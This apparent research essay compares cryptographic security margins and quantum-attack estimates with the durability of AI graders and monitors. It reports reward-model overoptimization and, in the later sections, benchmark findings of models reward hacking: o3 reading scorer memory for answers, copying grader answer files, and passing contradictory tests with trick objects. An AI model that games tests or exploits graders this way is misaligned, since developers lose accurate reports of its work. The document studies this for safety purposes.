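If a security margin shrinks at a steady rate, dividing the margin by that rate gives the number of years it will last. This calculation doesn't work for new attack ideas, because they arrive at no known rate and can remove any number of bits from the margin.

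The distinction is less sharp for RSA because the steady progress in factoring itself came from new ideas. Lenstra and Verheul list more than a dozen since the early 1970s. Each helped only somewhat, so together they look like a trend. Forecasts from that trend have overestimated public attackers. By the model's defaults, 512-bit RSA keys were adequate until 1986, and researchers first publicly factored one in 1999. An 829-bit key was adequate until 1996, and researchers publicly factored one in 2020. The gap grew from 13 years to 24, so public attackers improved more slowly than the model predicts. That is somewhat reassuring, but the trend can't be used to predict whether someone will find an idea like Shamir's.

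Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular scheme much weaker or worthless. For elliptic curves, which allow much shorter public keys than RSA, they gave two key lengths for 2026: 170 bits if attacks don't improve, and 205 if they improve as fast as attacks on RSA. But they admitted to a "fear or conviction" that any new insight against elliptic curves might be fatal, in which case the extra 35 bits would achieve little. Three groups had recently shown that one special family of curves was easy to break. Lenstra and Verheul advised picking curves at random, since such attacks tend to start from special structure.

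### Estimates for a machine that nobody has built

Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their model because it was unclear whether anyone could build one. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), cryptographers have known since Peter Shor's algorithm of the 1990s that a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves in polynomial time. An advance like this defeats a cryptosystem outright, and longer keys are a poor defense against it. But the algorithm needs hardware that doesn't yet exist, so planners have had three decades' notice, and they try to forecast when the hardware will be good enough.

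One half of that forecast is how large a machine the attack needs. Quantum bits, or qubits, have frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. They usually measure the computation by its number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that take substantial resources to carry out reliably. In May 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) puts that design at about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates.

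Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimated that the attack would take fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. Webster and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimated fewer than 100,000 qubits running for about a month, or a million running for eight hours. In October 2026, Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated about 23,000 qubits of a special type running for 3.14 days. Multiplying qubits by hours shows how much of the drop in qubit count came from running the machine for longer.

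| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days | 120 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, smallest machine | under 100,000 | 1 month | about 70 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, fastest run | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 million |
| Pappalardo, 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |

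Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed for the attack halved about every 17 months, close to the rate that Lenstra and Verheul assumed for RSA. The total effort fell by only a quarter, but the change still helps attackers, because one who has trouble building qubits would be willing to wait five days.

The 2026 figures are harder to compare because they are based on different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google, argues that the Pinnacle design might be harder to build than a larger, simpler machine, because it connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that can't lie flat. Pappalardo's main estimate assumes that one of the two basic types of qubit error never happens. Part of the apparent progress in 2026 therefore comes from assumptions about what engineers will achieve.

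Estimates for breaking elliptic curves have fallen too. For secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, the best result before 2026 needed around 200 million Toffoli gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a newer estimate, by Initio Intelligence, of 25 to 28 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. The Google paper estimates that the attack would need a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. On Pappalardo's hardware, breaking the curve would take at most 30,000 qubits and one hour, compared with three days for RSA-2048. Elliptic curves can have short keys because the known attacks on ordinary computers are slow, but those short keys make them easier than RSA to break with a quantum computer.

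### Messages that attackers keep

When a browser connects to a website, the two sides use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the traffic with a cipher such as AES. An attacker can record the whole exchange without being able to read it. If a quantum computer becomes available fifteen years later, the attacker can recover the secret key from the recorded agreement and read the traffic. Upgrading the website in the meantime protects new messages but not the recorded ones. This attack is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

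Encryption must therefore be replaced before the first machine that can break RSA is built, by at least as many years as the secrets must last. An agency that finishes replacing RSA in 2035, with files that must stay secret for twenty years, is relying on nobody having such a machine before 2055. Digital signatures are less urgent, because a forger can't use a machine built in 2040 to deceive someone in 2026.

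On 27 October 2026, NIST (2026) published its final road map for replacing public-key methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate RSA, elliptic curves and similar methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. In between, people may keep using them at their own risk. The most sensitive federal systems have to adopt quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. AES can stay in use, since NIST believes that symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet the lowest of its post-quantum categories.

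Past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at that pace the transition would end between 2034 and 2044. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* quotes the road map's statement that the new deadlines "leave little margin", and mentions a government audit that found agencies poorly prepared. Some parts of the internet have moved faster. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports the network company Cloudflare's figure that 73 per cent of the human traffic it carries now has post-quantum protection.

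NIST decided to tighten the schedule after five weeks. On 3 December, after Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for structured lattices, NIST (2026) repeated its confidence in the new standards but told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. NIST will publish earlier retirement dates but has not yet named them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

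CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new group of cryptographers who review such incidents, explains why hurrying towards the lattice standards is still the right choice, even though they have just lost some credibility. The new algorithm is still useless at real key sizes, while breaking RSA takes only a few billion gates. The algorithm's advantage also grows with the size of each structured block in the scheme, but the standards fix that size at 256 and add more blocks for more security. CIRG nonetheless expects someone to improve the attack soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time and need no quantum computer. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems must be.

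CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, which leaves a margin against gradual improvement in attacks. The rest of its advice, including the use of hybrids, is for cases where that margin fails. A hybrid combines schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve exchange, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose that traffic to anyone with only an ordinary computer. A hybrid helps only if no single method breaks both schemes, so combining RSA with elliptic curves would not protect against Shor's algorithm.

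CIRG also recommends agility, the ability to replace a scheme quickly, and wants NIST to standardize more designs so that users have something to switch to. Lenstra and Verheul could assume that users would drop a weakened cipher. The US National Security Agency now treats agility as something to plan for when buying equipment. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that the components a device uses to check its own software may be impossible to update after purchase. The agency wants owners to make those components quantum-resistant first, and to leave enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms.

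## Where does the comparison with cryptography fail?

The owner of a safeguard needs some idea of when it will fail to replace it in time. Cryptographers can estimate this for many of their schemes, but their estimates depend on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI safeguards.

### Computation and ingenuity

Cryptography assumes a limit on an attacker's computing power but not on the attacker's skill at inventing methods. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, traces this to the field's founders. Claude Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later assumed one with limited power, but both models treated the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer". A formal definition of security therefore covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, including those nobody has thought of.

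In practice, a security level is the number of operations the best published attack needs, so relying on it is a bet that nobody will soon find a much better attack. For hash functions, the definition of security itself depends on such a bet. SHA-512 turns an input of any length into 512 bits, so some two inputs must produce the same hash, which is called a collision. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a program that prints such a pair always exists, though people may be unable to write it down. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that calling SHA-512 collision-resistant means that, as far as anyone knows, no human being knows the algorithm. Rogaway proposes proving theorems with an explicit reduction that turns any attack on a larger scheme into a collision, so that the only bet on human ignorance is that nobody knows how to find one.

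Premises about graders and monitors often depend entirely on the policy not knowing about an exploit. For example, a policy might be able to earn full marks by overwriting the file that holds the expected answers. This takes only a few operations, so limiting the policy's computing power gives no protection once it has thought of doing so. In the toy search, such a limit restricts N, the number of attempts, but the developer can't calculate p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, the way a cipher designer can for random guesses at a key.

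A safeguard that relies on an attacker's ignorance can still work. *Extreme Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a password made of 17 null characters. It contains no randomness, but it tends to work because password crackers don't try it. It stops working when someone adds it to the list of guesses, and hardware prices don't help predict when that will happen. A developer who relies on a policy not finding a way around a safeguard has the same problem, and can't calculate an expiry date as Lenstra and Verheul did for symmetric keys.

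### Nothing as cheap as a key bit

Each extra key bit doubles a brute-force attacker's work but adds almost nothing to the user's. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256, which has four more rounds, increases the user's work by about 40 per cent and multiplies the attacker's by 2^128. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, says that cryptographers have exploited this imbalance for years and that computer security in general has nothing like it. In that field, attackers and defenders take turns to improve, and the advantage can shift suddenly from one to the other.

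Nobody has found anything comparable for graders or monitors. Slowing an attack by a fixed factor is a poor substitute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which presented attacks on seven defences for image classifiers, considers two defences that differ only in how long it takes to produce an image that fools them, one second for the first and ten for the second. It concludes that the second is no more robust. In cryptographic terms, a tenfold slowdown adds about 3.3 bits of security.

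A better candidate is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared the compute defenders use for this training with the compute attackers need to maintain the same success rate. If attackers had to double their compute each time defenders doubled theirs, the slope of the curve would be 1. The slope was below 1 for every size of the Pythia language model tested on a spam-detection task, so attackers could keep up by less than doubling theirs. With a slope of one half, for example, defenders would need a million times more training compute to make the attack require a thousand times more. In cryptography, adding ten bits to a key makes a brute-force search about a thousand times longer and requires almost no extra computation from the defender.

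*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also suggests that larger models with more adversarial training might eventually shift the advantage to defenders. But with a fixed slope of 2, the compute an attacker needs would grow only as the square of the defender's, whereas the compute needed to brute-force a key grows exponentially with the key's length.

Adding a tenth monitor to a system may help very little. If each monitor missed one misdeed in ten, and their misses were independent, every extra monitor would cut the share that gets past them all tenfold. But monitors built from similar models probably miss some of the same misdeeds, and an optimizer will search for whatever they all miss, as with the exploit that needs two unlikely conditions.

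### Little time under attack

AES has kept the same design for a quarter of a century, so every failed attack is evidence about the cipher people use today. Such evidence takes a long time to gather, even for very short designs. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses protocols in which computers exchange two to five messages to establish who they are and agree on a key. Needham helped design one in 1978. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe showed that someone who relays messages between two parties can impersonate one of them to the other. A flaw in another well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years.

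Safeguards for language models rarely stay the same for as long as cryptographic algorithms do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that companies update many leading models without saying so. Researchers may not know which version they tested, or whether their results apply to the current one.

Time alone would not solve the problem, though. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes ten years of work on stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. One such change made a classifier label a tabby cat as guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the subject. Carlini broke a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of its code, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 92 to 5 per cent. The best defences on a standard benchmark improved until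 about 2020, then improved little over the next four years.

AES still works after decades of public attack, but a decade of attacks on image classifiers mostly revealed defences that didn't work. A developer would learn more about a grader's weaknesses from a long trial, but has no reason to expect the grader to withstand it.

Companies also keep parts of their safeguards secret, which reduces outside testing. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to test whether secrecy helps. In its model, hackers choose between an open system that costs nothing to examine and a closed one that costs something. Some hackers report the flaws they find, and others exploit them. Exploiting a flaw usually pays better, so the cost of examining a closed system deters more of the hackers who would have reported it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, the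 open system is more likely to have its flaws found first by someone who reports them. This may not require many hackers. If five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1 per cent.

The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, and it doesn't immediately extend to cases where everyone pays a small cost. It also assumes that attackers choose their targets. This assumption fits safeguards against misuse by outsiders, but a policy in training can only look for flaws in the grader it is given. Against such a policy, a secret grader may well last longer than one whose code the policy can read.

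### No unit and no named problem

Research on image classifiers at least had a common measure. Attackers could change each pixel by at most, say, 8/255 of its full range, and researchers counted the resulting errors. The limit covered how much attackers could change, not how much work an attack took, but it let researchers compare defences. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a language model's safeguards, have no equivalent measure. Any text might be an attack, and "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, so a defence with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses.

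Rando and colleagues conclude that no one can properly quantify the security of any existing defence. A developer can therefore report that a grader survived a test, but can't express its safety margin as a number comparable to a cipher's security level.

AI safeguards also usually lack a reduction to a named problem. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, call an assumption separable if its truth doesn't depend on the application that uses it. RSA encryption is equally hard to undo whatever the message says, so every failed attempt to break it is evidence of security for all users. The premise that a policy can't find an exploit in a grader concerns one policy, one grader and one set of tasks. If any of these changes, much of the old evidence no longer applies.

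Reductions exist for a few narrow parts of AI. In the slides for his talk *Cryptography and AI*, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan describes one for embeddings, which turn images or words into lists of numbers so that similar items end up close together. An attacker may want to find two very different items whose numbers nearly match, for example to make an innocent picture look like a banned one. One way to shorten such a list is to multiply it by a random matrix. An attacker who knows the matrix can easily find a false match if the inputs can be any real numbers, but if they must be whole numbers in a limited range, finding a bad enough false match would require solving a new problem that Vaikuntanathan and his colleagues conjecture to be hard. The guarantee covers the shortening step, not the trained network that supplies the inputs.

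Some of the other results Vaikuntanathan lists help the attacker. A model more powerful than the filters on its inputs and outputs can get hidden messages past them with puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve. A reduction also needs a definition of what counts as a break, and for the larger goal of making an AI's aims match its developers' aims, he notes that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

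### Is an optimizer an adversary?

Anderson and Needham compare designing a security protocol to programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Training an AI system fits neither description well, because its errors are not random but can occur without anyone intending them.

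According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues against a security approach to training. He thinks that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, and points out that people don't raise children with a security mindset. He also distinguishes what a system does from what it wants, so a model that predicts human preferences need not want to make people more predictable. *Extreme Security* adds that debates about AI safety often imagine a supervillain who designed the AI to defeat each proposed check, although developers have some choice over what they build. It concedes that arguments that rely on this choice are fragile, because nobody can be confident how advanced AI will be built.

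*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training can test designers' assumptions even if nothing intends harm. Designers rely on assumptions about learning, such as that training won't produce a harmful policy. If these are true and cover everything that matters, the system is safe however capable it is. If one is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to discover this, or to learn something that follows from it. The designers would then be safer with a weaker learner, just as someone facing an adversary would be safer with a weaker adversary.

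One of its examples comes from the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations ate more of their own eggs and larvae, and others developed more slowly or became less fertile, but none evolved peaceful restraint. This happened without an adversary because Wade's selection rewarded any trait that kept the number of adults low.

Something similar could happen to a model that writes software. Suppose reviewers reward good performance and penalize any security holes they notice. A program that performs well but has a hole they miss gets full marks, so training reinforces writing holes that the reviewers can't see, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

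A commenter objected that a false assumption can do harm whether or not the system discovers it. For example, a nuclear reactor built on one can fail. An intelligent system might also realize that an assumption will fail later and do nothing about it. The reply was that the important assumptions concern the learner itself, such as the assumption that a model trained only to predict text won't learn long-term planning.

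This reply only partly works. If the assumption about planning is false, training may produce a planner, which is itself the failure even if the planner has never discovered anything about its designers' assumptions. Greater capability can still make the harm more likely. The objection also shows that the argument does not cover some errors. Wrong labels in medical training data can make even a weak model recommend dangerous doses, and a stronger model might detect the inconsistency and recommend safer ones. A hole in a test suite, by contrast, becomes more dangerous as policies get better at finding it.

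The argument also too readily treats every false assumption as one that training rewards exploiting. Training pushes a system to exploit a false assumption only if doing so would improve the score, as it did when the evolved circuit used stray radio signals. For those assumptions, the comparison with an adversary holds even without hostile intent. A plan that budgets only for stronger optimizers will miss the other false assumptions, which need ordinary quality control.

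A commenter on *Extreme Security* describes training as generating many possible systems and filtering out the bad ones. How much adversarial thinking this process needs depends partly on what fraction of the candidates are safe, which nobody knows. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is safe, and the checks pass every safe candidate and one unsafe candidate in a hundred. About eleven candidates in a thousand will pass, and ten of them will be unsafe. If half the candidates were safe, 99 per cent of those that pass the same checks would be safe. People who expect safe systems to be rare therefore have reason to worry about the checks even if no candidate is trying to fool them.

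### What still transfers

Developers can write down the attacker they assume. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because claims about a defence are otherwise often either impossible or trivial to refute. For a coding grader, the statement might be: "A policy that makes up to a million attempts, and can read the tests but not edit them, will pass with broken code less than 1 per cent of the time." Anyone can try to refute this claim, and the developer can see that it no longer applies if a new policy makes ten million attempts or can edit the tests.

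Anderson and Needham also urge designers to be explicit about their assumptions, and one of their cases shows why. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not tie it to the account number. A thief realized he could write someone else's account number on his card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. The encryption worked, but the system relied on an unstated assumption that nobody would alter the account number.

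The practice of inviting attacks also carries over from cryptography. Companies can pay outsiders to report flaws and promise not to sue them, and Park and Park count both as forms of openness. Carlini argues that testing against an adversary is useful even when the worry is an accident, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. For a policy that searches, this is true only if the tester searches at least as well as the policy does.

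Finally, developers can plan when to retire a safeguard. "Every key has a lifetime," writes Pavlovic, and in a sense so does every system. A grader's lifetime depends more on the policies it scores than on how much time has passed, so its developer could approve it for policies up to a measured level of capability and retire it above that level, even if no exploit has appeared. Since the measurement may miss some of what a policy can do, the developer should set that level below the strongest policy the grader has withstood.

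## How long can a grader withstand a stronger policy?

To retire a grader in time, a developer has to know how the quality of a policy's work changes as its scores rise. Researchers have measured this for reward models closely enough to fit a curve, but for test suites, which now grade much of the training of coding models, they have mostly counted how often models cheat.

### The best of 1,400 answers

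The curve comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed more human ratings than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained the graders, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

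They optimized a language model against each grader in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the grader picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

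As d grew, the grader's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between graders and between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors undo the gain.

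Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The true reward then peaks at 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence at that point is d² = 6.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the true reward peaks when choosing from about 1,400 answers and falls when choosing from more.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 |
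| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

Choosing from 200 billion answers gives the developer no better a result than using the first one. Stopping at 147 answers gives up only 4 per cent of the best possible reward, and the peak is at almost ten times as many answers. The reward curve is flat near its peak whatever the coefficients, so a developer who knows where the peak is can stop well short of it while losing little reward.

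Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Scores on individual questions are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small grader scored highest out of ten from the policy was a sponge. Out of a hundred, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

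If the grader's errors were only well-behaved random noise, selecting for high scores would favor some answers that scored well by luck, but the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those the grader learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the grader may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

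Larger graders peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the grader's size, while β fell smoothly. In the worked example, halving β to 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5, so the grader would withstand a choice among 200 billion answers instead of 1,400. But β falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each further reduction requires multiplying the grader's size. The grader also needs enough data, since graders of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

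The size of the policy hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the grader's score and the gold score. This suggests that the amount of optimization against a grader, rather than the size of the policy, makes the grader unreliable. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately. They warn that their formulas may no longer hold once policies can.

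The distance d is also a poor substitute for a security level in bits. Reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so a distance's safety under one method is weak evidence that it is safe under the other. A small, well-aimed change to a policy can also greatly alter its behaviour.

A developer can replace the grader during training by collecting new comparisons and training a new one. If the developer used k graders in succession, each over an equal distance, the formula for reinforcement learning would gain a term βd log k, and the peak would move k times as far out. This assumes that every new grader is as good as the first and that distances add up.

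Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and graders with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its new formula, which accounts for how much comparison data the grader had, explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. However, all three studies used a model to decide what counts as good, so their curves don't include the error introduced when human raters sometimes choose answers that only look right.

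### The car that never merged

A smooth curve gives some warning before the peak, but in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with almost no warning. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the policy's actions or the quality of its observations.

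In five of the nine cases, more capable policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, and true reward dropped sharply.

Policies of different sizes controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, so the many cars on the highway could drive faster. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

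Anyone who had watched only the small policies would have seen sensible driving. The two rewards were negatively correlated here, so checking their correlation could have given a warning. But this was the only negative correlation among the cases Pan and colleagues checked, and hacking also occurred where the correlation was positive. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50.

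The insulin task is one of the less alarming of the five cases, because the failure was a real mistake in the reward but hardly a trick by the policy. Larger policies did reduce the patient's health risk, as they were rewarded for doing. The result counts as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, which the designers had left out.

Gao and colleagues probably found a gradual decline because a reward model has many small errors and their curve averages over many questions, which hides jumps on single questions. The highway reward instead had one large flaw, which a policy either used or didn't. A test suite that lets a program overwrite the expected answers is more like the highway reward, so its developer shouldn't count on a gradual decline.

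### How often do models cheat?

By 2025, leading models were finding such flaws without being told to look. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on tests by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Its program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and kept the scorer from measuring the real running time.

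METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two detection methods missed some cheating that the other caught.

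Whether a clever program counts as a cheat can be a matter of opinion. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that nobody could pass honestly. For example, where a function should return 2, a test might require 3. They told the models to follow the written instructions, so every pass was a cheat.

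When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. When two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the cheats took skill. In one, o3 made two objects compare as unequal until the test had sorted them and as equal afterwards, which satisfied both contradictory checks.

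Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic, which makes these models, supported the work and employs one of its three authors, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. According to Zhong and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.1, the safety document published with the model, includes a test on impossible tasks but doesn't explain how the company built or scored them, so it doesn't resolve the question.

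*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides independent support. It tested 13 models on tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps.

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
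| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but only o3 used exploits, so capability alone can't explain the exploit rates. Training method may also matter. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero then learned by reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. R1-Zero solved slightly more tasks and used exploits more than twenty times as often. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

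*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better a model's program does on tests the model can see than on hidden ones. This gap was smaller for more capable models, which appears to contradict the finding that stronger models cheat more. But a weak model may also fail hidden tests because it writes poor code, so the gap doesn't measure only cheating. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The trend is loose, but the worst gap reached 100 points in tasks of more than 25,000 lines.

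Across these results, rates rise with capability and fall with better training. In Anthropic's recent models, the effect of better training outweighed the effect of capability, at least on these tests.

### Able or willing

A model uses an exploit only if it is both able and inclined to. If a model could exploit a grader on 10 per cent of tasks and would do so half the time, the measured exploit rate would be 5 per cent. If its successor could exploit the grader on 90 per cent of tasks but would do so only one time in twenty, the rate would be 4.5 per cent. The grader would have lost nearly all its resistance, and the low rate would depend on the successor's restraint, but a developer who watched only the rate would think the grader had held up slightly better.

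Something like this has probably happened with the Claude models. Since Opus 4.5 solves as many of Thaman's tasks as o3 does, it very likely could have found the same answer files. A developer who trusts the grader is then relying on the model not to use them.

METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain that cheating. On some other tasks, however, it consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted.

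Making tasks harder helps to separate ability from inclination, because it can either increase or decrease cheating. On the impossible tasks, models cheated less when the original task was harder. There was no honest way to pass, so the difficulty only made cheating harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained in a setting that allowed cheating. They cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and the paper attributes this to the difficulty of carrying out the cheat.

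Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. The median successful honest run then took 23 steps instead of 12. The average exploit rate doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent, and every model's rate rose. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, although neither increase is significant on its own. Restraint that holds on a short task may fail on a long one, so a rate of zero on easy tasks is weak evidence that a margin exists.

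Researchers can also remove the opportunity to cheat and see whether models still try. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 repair tasks from large software projects, after blocking the internet and deleting every later version of the code that might contain the fix. Nearly all of the eight models, which came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and other Chinese developers, still looked for it. They usually tried the task honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then the raw storage beneath it, and finally the whole disk. At least one model searched for the fix on 18 of the 20 tasks. One of the two exceptions was a task to correct a malformed email address.

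Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempt that Gui counts as cheating. The study is small, with three runs per task and no GPT models, and some of the actions it counts, such as listing installed software, can be ordinary engineering. Its results still match Thaman's on both points: models search for shortcuts more when tasks are harder, and some training suppresses this.

A developer could measure a model's ability more directly by ordering it to exploit the grader and counting how often it succeeds. The difference between that rate and the rate without the order would show how much the developer is relying on the model's restraint.

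### Repairing the grader

Developers can also lower the rate without retraining the model. Giving the model instructions, letting it give up and protecting the grader better have each worked in some tests.

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loose ones, on puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, on real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
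| Option to stop and call for a person, on real software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
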